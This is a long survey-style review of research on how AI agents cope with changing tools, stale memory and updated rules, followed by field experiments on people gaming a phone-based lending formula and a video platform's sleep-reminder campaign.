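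The same agents were much less dependable when they repeated a task with the tools unchanged. All the models were inconsistent, often failing tasks they had solved before, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

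Rewording the requests also lowered accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small errors. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline's tools leave few valid ways to handle a request, while an agent searching the open web can misread a question slightly and search for the wrong thing.

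### Do the two studies conflict?

In one study agents coped well with altered tools, and in the other they lost about a seventh of their score, but the two studies made very different changes. Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of information but kept its meaning, and they note that they did not test new versions of an interface or reorganised databases. Liu and colleagues changed which tools existed, what they could do and how they were described.

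The difference between format and meaning explains much of the gap but not all of it, because rewriting a description seemed to lower performance by 0.81 points even though the tool's behaviour stayed the same. The effect of a change may depend on whether it suggests a different plan. If a booking website renames "postcode" to "postal_code", a delivery agent follows the same steps, but if the site adds a second booking tool, or a remark that drivers can check bay sizes first, the agent may do something new and unnecessary. This would fit the rise in planning errors without a matching rise in invalid calls. It would also fit the trouble with reworded requests, since a request shapes the plan too.

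That explanation is untested because the studies also differ in other ways. They used different tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model in both. Rabanser and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the final database or answer was correct, while Liu and colleagues used a model to grade performance on a scale. An agent that found half the trains would fail the first test but get partial credit in the second.

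### Adding tools, skills and helper agents

Adding a tool looked like the most harmful change in the MCP experiment. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied only additions. They call everything around the model its harness, which includes tools, skills (written procedures that the agent can look up) and specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work.

The researchers took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of business workflows and one of varied professional work. They made the most widely needed capabilities available first and added less widely needed ones in later stages. Each task entered at the first stage where everything it required was available, and nothing was later removed or changed. They started a fresh agent at every stage, so habits from earlier stages could not affect the results. If one agent solved a task and an agent at a later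 stage failed it, the cause was either the added capabilities or chance.

The agent did worse on earlier tasks whether it was given more tools, skills or helper agents. Ke and colleagues report losses of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents in their overview, but 5.3%, 4.0% and 34.7% in their summary of the largest losses. Helper agents caused the largest loss in both sets of figures. But the 34.7% figure comes from the professional tasks, of which the agent solved only about 4% with all the helpers available, so the loss there probably amounts to one or two tasks.

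The workflow tasks offer better evidence of how helpers cause failures. The lead agent failed previously solved tasks more often because it had stopped calling a helper it still needed than because it had called an irrelevant new one.

The loss in the skills result is puzzling because agents running on GPT-5 opened almost none of the available skills. The skills they didn't open are unlikely to have misled them, although the longer list of titles might have, so some of the loss may be variation between runs.

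Overall, agents with the full catalogue of tools solved more of the workflow tasks (30.2%) than agents with only the tools each task required (26.0%), but they processed nearly three times as much text. Extra tools may let an agent check its work or find another route, even if it does worse on a few earlier tasks.

Ke and colleagues also let agents learn from experience between stages. With the full catalogue of tools, the best memory method raised success on the workflow tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. On the professional tasks, agents did worse with most memory methods than with no memory. A method that rewrote the agent's standing instructions helped it keep solving earlier tasks, but it reduced success on newly added professional tasks by 28.5%.

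### Changing tools and data together

A real update often changes several things at once. A shop that starts to offer payment in instalments needs new records, rules on who qualifies, and new checkout tools. If a researcher adds only a tool, it may refer to data that don't exist. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this by representing the whole environment as a graph.

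Each node of the graph is a piece of information, such as a customer's ID or the items in an order. An arrow runs from one node to another if a tool or a relation in the data leads from the first to the second. For example, one tool might take a customer's ID and return a list of orders, and another might take an order and return a list of products. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system updates the data, the tools and their tests to match. Versions with serious defects do not go on to the next step.

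The changes always come in the same order: they add a capability, such as instalments, then add shortcuts, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to past purchases, and then remove tools or data. Li and colleagues started with one online shop with 51 tools and generated 200 versions of it, which have 384 distinct tools in total. They also built a smaller set for airline booking. To write a task, the system picks a connected part of the current graph and fills it with customers and orders. It accepts any sequence of tool calls that gets the agent the required facts, because a fixed list of correct calls would be out of date after each change.

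Five models completed these shares of the steps in the shop's tasks:

| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

After the removals, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop, yet completed fewer steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts to use withdrawn tools. If an operator paid for each call, the cost per task would have more than doubled.

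Here removals did the most damage and additions often coincided with higher scores, roughly the reverse of the MCP experiment. The designs explain much of this difference. When Liu and colleagues removed a tool, another tool took over its function. Li and colleagues could remove the access itself, leaving a longer route or none. They also drew new tasks for each version that could use the new tools. In the MCP experiment the tasks never needed an added tool, so it could do little except distract the agent. Keeping the task fixed therefore shows the harm from an addition but leaves out most of its benefit. Drawing new tasks includes the benefit, but some of the difference in scores may then come from easier or harder tasks.

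Li and colleagues also gave agents records from earlier versions of the shop. With these records, most models made fewer tool calls, but their success rates often fell, apparently because the records described tools and routes that had changed. Two other benchmarks, ReScopeBench and EvoArena, focus on whether agents stop relying on such outdated knowledge.

### What simulated changes leave out

Liu and colleagues used a model that rates similarity to compare their simulated code changes with real updates. Simulated and real changes scored 0.63, successive real updates of the same server scored 0.71, and random pairs scored 0.42. The simulated changes therefore resemble real ones, but this doesn't show that harmful changes are as common in practice as in the experiment. The researchers also left out servers that require an access key, which are the ones companies tend to maintain.

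In all these experiments, the agent could read an up-to-date list of tools before it started. Real tools can change halfway through a task, or without anyone updating their descriptions. If a payment tool switched from pounds to pence without notice, an agent that had read every description carefully would still pay a hundredth of what it owed. The experiments also leave out many of the updates that cause trouble in practice, because researchers discard simulated versions that fail their tests, while a real developer may release a faulty one by mistake.

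The experiments also leave out the people around a deployed agent. A van firm, for example, can pin a tool's version, try an update on a few bookings, or correct the agent's instructions after the first complaint. The firm therefore cannot predict from a 14% fall on a benchmark how many bookings it would lose.

The newest model in the four studies came out in May 2026, and stronger ones have been released since. Ke and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5, which was already old by then. A newer model could change their results a lot, though it is hard to predict how much. GPT-5 used almost none of the skills available to it, whereas GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent and offered only the relevant skills, used 82% of them.

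## Experiments on whether agents give up outdated knowledge

An agent that keeps notes does not have to rediscover its environment for every task. Suppose a delivery agent needs ten minutes to find out which entrance a warehouse uses, and a van that goes to the wrong one loses 30 minutes. If the entrance never changes, a note saves ten minutes per delivery. If the entrance has changed since the last visit with probability p, relying on the note loses 30p minutes on average, while checking always takes ten. The agent should therefore rely on the note only if p is below a third. If going to the wrong entrance would lose 1,000 minutes, the agent should check whenever p is above 1%.

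An agent rarely knows p, just as a forecaster rarely knows how many days of old data to keep. The problem is worst after a silent change, which nobody tells the agent about and which it has to discover by acting. Until it discovers the change, its notes contain outdated knowledge, meaning information that was once correct but no longer is, like some of the records from earlier versions of the online shop.

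### Silent changes in simulated workplaces

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ReScopeBench to measure both the benefit and the harm. It has 18 simulated applications, such as railway booking, medical appointments and warehouse robots, and 352 tasks in total. In each application, the agent works through 16, 24 or 32 tasks in order. The researchers make 26 changes along the way without telling the agent. For example, the railway replaces the trains on some routes, and some agencies lose the authority to request emergency vehicles. Each change makes some of the agent's knowledge outdated and leaves the rest valid.

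The agent also has a budget for lookups and actions, enough for the tasks and some rechecking but not for a complete new search. Each of 20 models went through every series twice. In one run it kept its notes and a searchable history, and in the other the researchers erased both after each task. Software graded the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the 20 models, judged whether the saved notes matched the current environment, and a second OpenAI model agreed with about 99% of its decisions.

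| Model | Score without notes | Score with notes | With notes, first task after a change | Required updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.86 | 81.12 | 50.37 | 37.63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.86 | 77.50 | 42.11 | 29.37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.94 | 74.98 | 46.75 | 33.27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.55 | 66.23 | 30.29 | 17.50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.07 | 62.48 | 38.21 | 29.05% |
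| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 14.96 | 12.38 | 12.91% |

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score with notes and recorded the most updates, but it still missed more than 60% of the updates after the first affected task. Its score on those tasks was still about twice its average without notes. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but they suggest that partly outdated notes were better than none. The budgets contribute to this result, since an agent with unlimited lookups would need its notes less. Each model ran each series only once per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

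A low update score can mean that the agent failed to correct a note or that it never had the note. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues traced 487 cases in which the relevant notes were right before the change. Agents had correctly replaced 21% of the outdated content after the first affected task, and 43%, 59% and 65% after the next three. They kept 88–91% of the content that was still valid.

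At first, outdated entries remained mostly because agents had not rechecked them. In a file-management application, the researchers followed 122 outdated entries. After the first affected task, agents had not corrected 101 of them and, according to the lookup logs, had not rechecked them either. Three tasks later, agents had rechecked 118 entries, but only 92 of those were correct. Of the other 26, agents had never properly recorded 12 and had recorded 14 correctly but then lost the corrections. One model saved the new folder identifiers in its memory but left the old ones in a separate file of procedures, so its notes contradicted each other.

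GPT-5.5 made a better correction in the same application. It tried to file a document in a folder that had moved, and the software returned a misleading message that the request broke the delivery policy, which had not changed. GPT-5.5 marked its note as out of date, and two tasks later it looked up both the policy and the folder. It then replaced the folder's identifier in the note, kept the five other details, and used the corrected note for five later deliveries without looking anything up again.

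Checking too much can also be a mistake. In one clinical-records task, the agent had 17 units to make four corrections. Each correction used two units, and each check used five. Four models that Huang and colleagues compared all had the right information in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on it and made all four corrections using eight units. GPT-5.4 used 15 units rechecking three records, which left enough for only one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro checked just one record, which its notes marked as doubtful, and made all four corrections using 13 units in total.

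How quickly agents recovered depended on what had changed. When the locations of things changed, the advantage of having notes shrank by 36 points but returned almost completely by the fourth affected task. When the tools that would complete a job changed, the advantage shrank by 37 points and was still nearly nine points below its earlier level by the fourth affected task. Only two of the 26 changes involved tools, so this difference may not hold elsewhere.

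### Choosing between old and new values

An agent in ReScopeBench may use an old value because it has not yet seen the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley ruled out that explanation by giving models a complete history, including every update, and asking for the current value. They call it "stale binding" when a model answers with an earlier value of the right variable.

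The hardest test used logs of 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots. Each operation moved the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle, but operations that were cancelled or run only as a trial did not count. The model then had to name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly. Nine of Claude's 22 failures were responses that reached the output limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received a snapshot of the final slot contents instead of the log.

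These failures probably have more to do with the difficulty of long calculations than with a preference for old information. The models had no tools, so they had to trace the item move by move. In one case, Opus followed the chain correctly through 210 moves, about three-quarters of the log, and then misread one. A full trace would therefore take roughly 280 moves, and a model that gets 99.8% of moves right would finish 57% of such traces without a mistake. That is close to Opus's actual score of 58% (18 of its 31 completed answers). Its wrong answers did name earlier occupants of the slot, but nearly any wrong answer would, because after so many moves nearly every item has been in nearly every slot. A deployed agent could run a short program or query the warehouse database instead.

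Simpler tests by Guo and colleagues give better evidence of stale binding. The researchers repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, then asked models for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of that variable. It was nearly perfect on equally long texts without reassignments, so length alone did not cause the errors. Larger and newer models stayed accurate through more updates. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

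When small models wrongly answer with an old value, their internal activations still contain the current one. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current value from these activations. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was 3–6%. These results don't show that the models use this information.

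The researchers therefore examined attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. They measured what share of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was about 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

Outdated values can together draw more attention than the current value, even when the current value gets more than any single old one. Suppose the current value gets five times as much attention as each old value, and the model copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. With one old value, the model answers correctly 5/6 of the time, or 83%. With ten old values, it answers correctly 5/15 of the time, or 33%.

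Guo and colleagues tested whether attention causes the errors by shifting it towards the current value, without retraining the models. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that attention is a cause of the errors in those models, but the method needs access to a model's internals and separate software that already knows which value is current. Such software could instead add a reminder to the prompt. With a reminder, Mistral-7B did better than with shifted attention, reaching 98%, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse, reaching 65%. The researchers could not examine the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, which may fail for other reasons.

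Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They revised constraints such as budgets in 24 purchasing and scheduling scenarios and asked models to choose the best action. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were missing, cut off or in the wrong format, so every choice that the grading software could read was optimal. Outdated instructions in the context are therefore not enough to mislead a strong reasoning model, at least when the history contains no more than about a hundred clearly worded instructions.

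### Four ways in which memory decays

An agent that works for months cannot keep its whole history in context. A memory system selects what to store and what to retrieve for each task, and either step can go wrong even if the model reasons well. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of decay and measures them with a benchmark called AgingBench.

Compression failures occur when the system shortens its notes and drops a detail that a later task needs. In interference failures, the detail is still in storage, but the agent retrieves a similar entry instead, so an agent asked for one client's budget may give another's. Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent answers with the old version. Maintenance failures follow work on the agent itself, for example when an operator replaces the model that writes the notes and the new model drops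 facts that the old one kept.

The researchers ran ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 sessions and replaced the model at session 30 to measure maintenance losses. Five of the systems had these losses when GPT-6 Luna wrote the notes and answered the questions:

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old version | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
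|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Notes that the model consolidates to fit a limit | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

MemoryOS and the raw search keep every version of a fact, so they often retrieve an old one. The consolidating system tracks changing facts well but loses nearly all the facts that never change. For a delivery firm, it might keep this week's diesel rules but lose the record of which customers have a loading ramp.

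A better model improves only the parts of memory management that the model itself handles. When models managed their own notes, the older GPT-4o mini gave outdated answers for 50% of changed facts, compared with 6% for GPT-6 Luna. With MemoryOS, the rate fell only from 87% to 85%, because the model often didn't receive the current version of the fact. Before paying for a stronger model, an operator who sees outdated answers should therefore check whether the right entry was in storage and whether the model received it.

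Zhu and colleagues mostly asked direct questions, which probably overstates how well the systems would perform in use. When they requested work that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the systems asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

### Keeping a history of changes

Agents sometimes need to keep old information. A rule that no longer applies to the latest version of some software may still apply to a customer who uses an older one, and may apply to everyone again after a rollback. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called EvoMem for such cases. Whenever an agent revises its memory, EvoMem saves the old entry, the new entry, the reason for the change and the supporting evidence. The agent normally uses the latest memory but can retrieve past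 changes relevant to its task.

The EvoArena benchmark has three parts. The first contains 441 command-line tasks in which the goal stays the same while conditions such as file paths or permissions change between versions. The second follows software projects through successive updates, and the third tests whether an assistant can keep track of a user's changing preferences. Accuracy averaged 39.6% across eight models and the three parts. EvoMem raised it by 1.5 percentage points. It also raised the share of each chain of related tasks that agents completed without a failure by 3.7 points, though the researchers score this measure somewhat differently in each part.

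The 39.6% does not measure how much outdated knowledge hurts, because the standard command-line agent had no old notes to give up. It had no lasting memory and received instructions for the current version. EvoMem's 2.4-point gain in the command-line part may therefore come from having any record of earlier attempts, rather than a history of changes specifically. Completing a whole chain is also harder than completing one task, even for an agent that adapts without trouble. If agents had a 43.6% chance of success on each of five command-line versions and the results were independent, they would complete 1.6% of chains. They completed 21.5%, because their successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

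The preference test is a fairer trial of EvoMem because both versions of the agent had a memory. EvoMem raised average accuracy from 47.3% to 49.0%, although accuracy fell by 2.9 points for one model, GLM-5.1. In a more detailed analysis, EvoMem added 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had developed over time but slightly reduced accuracy on questions about conflicting preferences.

On the software projects, Xu and colleagues found that three models broke previously working features less often with EvoMem, in 6.3% of cases instead of 9.1%. But two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, solved fewer tasks with it. A history of changes seems useful for answering questions about the past and for protecting earlier work, but it gives the agent more old material to sort through.

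### Updating an agent's rules

An agent usually gets an error message when it uses an old folder address, but it may get no signal when it follows an old rule, so someone has to notice the problem and correct the rule. Researchers have recently proposed several systems that turn such corrections into lasting changes.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's interpretation of written rules. Before release, a developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done. A second AI agent then rewrites the relevant entry in a bank of instructions, which the first agent consults before it acts. For example, an airline's written policy appears to offer delayed passengers compensation only if they also want to change or cancel their booking, but the airline means to offer it either way.

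The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 21 airline tasks that depended on such gaps. Its success rate rose from 1% to 74%, compared with 90% when people wrote the clarifications. When the developer reported only whether the agent had passed or failed, the rate reached 31%, so most of the improvement depended on the explanations. The agent succeeded in all four attempts on only 48% of the tasks, so it was less reliable than the average suggests.

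The agent can use a new entry without anyone approving it, and a correction can go too far. After one correction about travel insurance, the agent also began to let customers cancel when they had changed their plans for reasons the insurance did not cover. A later test exposed the mistake, and the system narrowed the rule. Choi and colleagues took their "true" rules from places where the benchmark's answer key contradicted its written policy. Others had treated these contradictions as errors in the key. The rules never changed during the test, so the results show that an agent can learn an unwritten requirement from explanations, but not that it will notice when a requirement changes.

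*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check, used at BMO Financial Group on an AI system that audits documents people submit with mortgage applications. The method rewrites the system's written procedures in response to reviewers' notes, failures and policy amendments, then tests each new version on separate categories of cases. No category's pass rate may fall more than 5% below its starting level, so a category that starts at 80% must stay at 76% or above. In one run, this rule blocked four of nine candidates that looked better on overall accuracy and cost. A compliance officer can read every change, but the automatic tests determine which versions qualify.

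ESCROW scored 80% on 210 cases that it had not used for its updates, compared with 71% for the best alternative and 60% for procedures that experts had edited by hand. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts was right, which is generous because an auditor normally gets only one. ESCROW also ranked first with a single attempt, though every method scored lower.

ESCROW also retests cases that earlier updates fixed. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback with and without this step. The score on past cases stayed near 84% with it, but fell from 86% to 70% without it, as new updates undid earlier fixes. On new cases, the difference was about three points and could be due to chance.

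In PolicyBank and ESCROW, a language model interprets the updated text each time. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead updates executable rules, such as one that blocks confidential data from being sent outside the company. A language model proposes a change based on feedback, and a conventional program rejects it if the rule is invalid or conflicts with another. A rule that passes takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it. On three safety and security benchmarks, VEPA had the best F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of real problems it catches. That comparison includes only events to which VEPA's active rules apply. A language model also translates each event into the fields that the rules use, so a correct rule can still give the wrong result if, for example,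 the model mislabels an outside recipient as internal.

Waiting for evidence makes sense when a risk becomes clear gradually, but a diesel ban applies immediately. Retesting old cases has a related weakness, because it assumes that the old answers are still right. After the ban, every past case that rewards a diesel route through the centre counts against a procedure that correctly avoids such routes. Someone has to find and correct those cases before the update can pass.

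## Field experiments on how people and platforms respond

In field experiments, researchers change an algorithm that real people deal with and measure how those people change their behavior. In the experiments on agents, researchers instead changed a simulated environment and measured how the AI system coped.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate people's response to a platform's change from what would have happened anyway. Suppose a Chinese video platform changes its recommendations at the end of April, and late-night viewing rises by 20% over the next week. That week includes the May Day holiday, when many people can sleep in, so viewing might have risen without the change. If the platform instead changes recommendations for a randomly chosen half of its users, both halves have the same holiday. If viewing then rises by 20% among users with the new recommendations and by 12% among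 the rest, the new recommendations made viewing about 7% higher than it would have been without them. With enough users, random assignment also balances differences that nobody thought to measure, such as how many people in each half work night shifts.

### Paying people to fool an app

Some lenders in developing countries decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

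To measure this kind of gaming, the researchers built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. In the final stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a high earner, for example. A randomly chosen group also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how changes in their behaviour would affect their pay.

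### Building a rule that expects gaming

A standard prediction rule is fitted to people's natural behaviour, whereas the researchers' "strategy-robust" rule is fitted to the behaviour they expect once people know the rule. In a simple version with one input x, the payment is k + bx, where b is the weight on the input and k is a constant.

The researchers used the flat-payment weeks to measure each person's natural behaviour, and the random rewards to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed the same quadratic cost of gaming as Hennessy and Goodhart, so a person who earns b per unit of a behaviour changes it by b/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. For outgoing texts, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was 0.48, so the same reward should produce only about two extra calls.

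They also estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. If the app subtracted the average inflation from every payment, people who game more would still receive too much, and people who game less would receive too little.

Finally, a computer searched for the k and b that minimise the average of

(y − k − b(x + b/cᵢ))²,

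where y is the right payment for a person, x is that person's natural behaviour and cᵢ is the person's cost of changing it. The app cannot know each new user's cost, so the method averages over the estimated range of costs. A standard rule leaves out the term b/cᵢ.

Suppose the right payment equals x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the people cannot change x, and the other half raise it by 2 for each unit of weight.

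| Rule | b | k | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Standard, minus the average inflation | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Ignore x | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Robust | 0.59 | −0.35 | 0.29 |

Even with the average inflation subtracted, the standard rule does no better than a rule that ignores x. The robust rule uses x but gives it less weight, so there is less to gain from gaming it.

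The rules in the experiment differed similarly. The standard rule predicted income by adding 0.63 cents per outgoing call and 0.07 cents per incoming text, and deducting 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents per outgoing call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent, because people can easily change how many texts they send. It ignored incoming texts and deducted 0.12 cents per evening text, which people found harder to manipulate.

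### The cost of disclosing the rule

The researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid, given the person's true characteristics. The typical errors, measured as root mean squared error across eight characteristics, were:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

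Compared with the hidden standard rule, error was 23% higher when the standard rule was disclosed and 9.3% higher when a disclosed robust rule replaced it. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 11% compared with its own hidden version. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported 8% instead of 9.3% for the same comparison, based on three characteristics and about a fifth as many observations.

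When both rules were public, the robust rule's advantage of 51 cents was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate as either rule. The experiment is a better test of how people game a formula than of how well phone use predicts income.

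Some of the robust rule's advantage may come from its smaller weights. The 2020 paper suggests this as a possible reason the robust rule also did slightly better when the rules were hidden. In simulations based on the estimated costs, retraining the standard rule was not a dependable substitute, because its performance came close to the robust rule's after about four rounds and then got worse.

### People misjudge what a hidden rule rewards

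Participants who knew the target but not the formula often did the opposite of what would have earned them money. Those who tried to look like high earners made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts a week, although the formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those two changes could be due to chance, but the pattern held across the experiment. When the formula was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, and 21% did so by a statistically significant amount, compared with the 2% or 3% that chance would normally produce. When participants could see the formula, 75% of the changes went in the right direction.

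*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites the Kenyan data in a critique of models that assume perfectly rational gaming. In the standard model, a stable rule may exist only if everyone games perfectly, and the best rule can do serious harm if they don't. For example, the school that wanted to admit families with at least 50 books set its cutoff at 149 because it expected them to buy the rest. A family with 80 books would lose its place if it misjudged the rule or refused to buy books it didn't need, though a cutoff of 50 would have admitted it.

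Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found evidence in user studies that people misjudge how much each input counts in a classifier's decision (*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*). People who do this put too much effort into some inputs and too little into others. Their mistakes can leave the firm using the classifier better or worse off than if they gamed it perfectly rationally.

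Outsiders also misjudge gaming. The Kenyan researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff of the centre that ran the experiment, to predict how participants would respond to rewards. The costs of gaming implied by their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Such rough guesses can still be useful. In simulations of a disclosed rule, reported in the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, the surveyed costs delivered about four-fifths of the robust method's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

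### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers fixed each formula in advance, and only the people adapted. On most large platforms, the algorithm adapts too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

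The platform scores videos for each user and shows those with the highest scores. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it raised the scores of the sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the boosted group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

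The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use, but during the campaign late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

These are averages over everyone in the boosted group, most of whom never received a reminder. If the campaign affected only those who received one, it raised their late-night use by about 93%. That is a large effect for one clip, usually under 30 seconds long, when the average user receives about 3,200 videos in eight days.

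Chance does not plausibly explain the rises in total and late-night use. Luo and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each person's eight days were independent, which makes the results look too precise. But even if all eight days were perfectly correlated, the rise in total use would be more than four standard errors from zero, and the rise in late-night use more than 12.

### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

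Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign helped the recommender correct wrong estimates of what its users like. If a recommender wrongly estimates that someone dislikes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Similarly, a delivery agent that stops using a road after a closure collects little evidence that the road has reopened. The boost made the recommender show a celebrity clip anyway, which the researchers call forced exploration. Some viewers responded well, and the recommender updated its estimates. After the boost ended, it kept showing those viewers videos they liked more.

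Several findings support this explanation over a simple reaction to the reminders. A novelty effect should have faded when the campaign ended. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted recommender does not control, did not change, though it probably would have risen if the celebrities had made people fonder of the platform in general. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. did not change their use either.

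The mix of recommended videos also changed for at least eight weeks. The share of games rose by 3.9% and the share of anime by 2.5%, while cars fell by 1.8% and farming by 1.5%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

With the reminders, viewers became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been larger for celebrity-related videos.

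Other details fit less well. After the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by 0.6%, far less than the share of games did. The share of music fell by 1%, although 11 of the 28 celebrities were singers. The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

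The mix may have changed for a simpler reason. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, anything that keeps them up later will raise those shares, even if the recommender learns nothing new. Habit could then explain why the change lasted. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help test this.

Random assignment shows that the campaign raised use, but it cannot show that the recommender's learning caused the increase, because the platform let the recommender learn from both groups. A stronger test would add a third group that received the boost but whose responses to the reminders were kept out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high in that group too, the recommender's learning from those responses could not be the main explanation.

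Whatever the mechanism, an operator who counted only how many people watched the reminders would have called the campaign a success, and one who stopped measuring on May 6 would have missed weeks of extra use.

### Measuring a platform's power to steer

The sleep campaign changed people's behaviour by accident, but a platform could do the same on purpose. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far it could go. For each action f that a firm could take, such as a new ranking formula, they compare each person's data now, z(u), with the data that person would produce under f, z_f(u). Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

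P = max over f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)),

where dist measures the size of a change. (The exact definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day, and a new formula would change this to 15, 20 and 15. The changes are 5, 0 and 15 minutes, an average of 6.7. Average viewing would fall by only 3.3 minutes, but this measure counts both rises and falls as positive changes. If no other formula would cause a larger average change, the platform's performative power over political viewing is 6.7 minutes a day.

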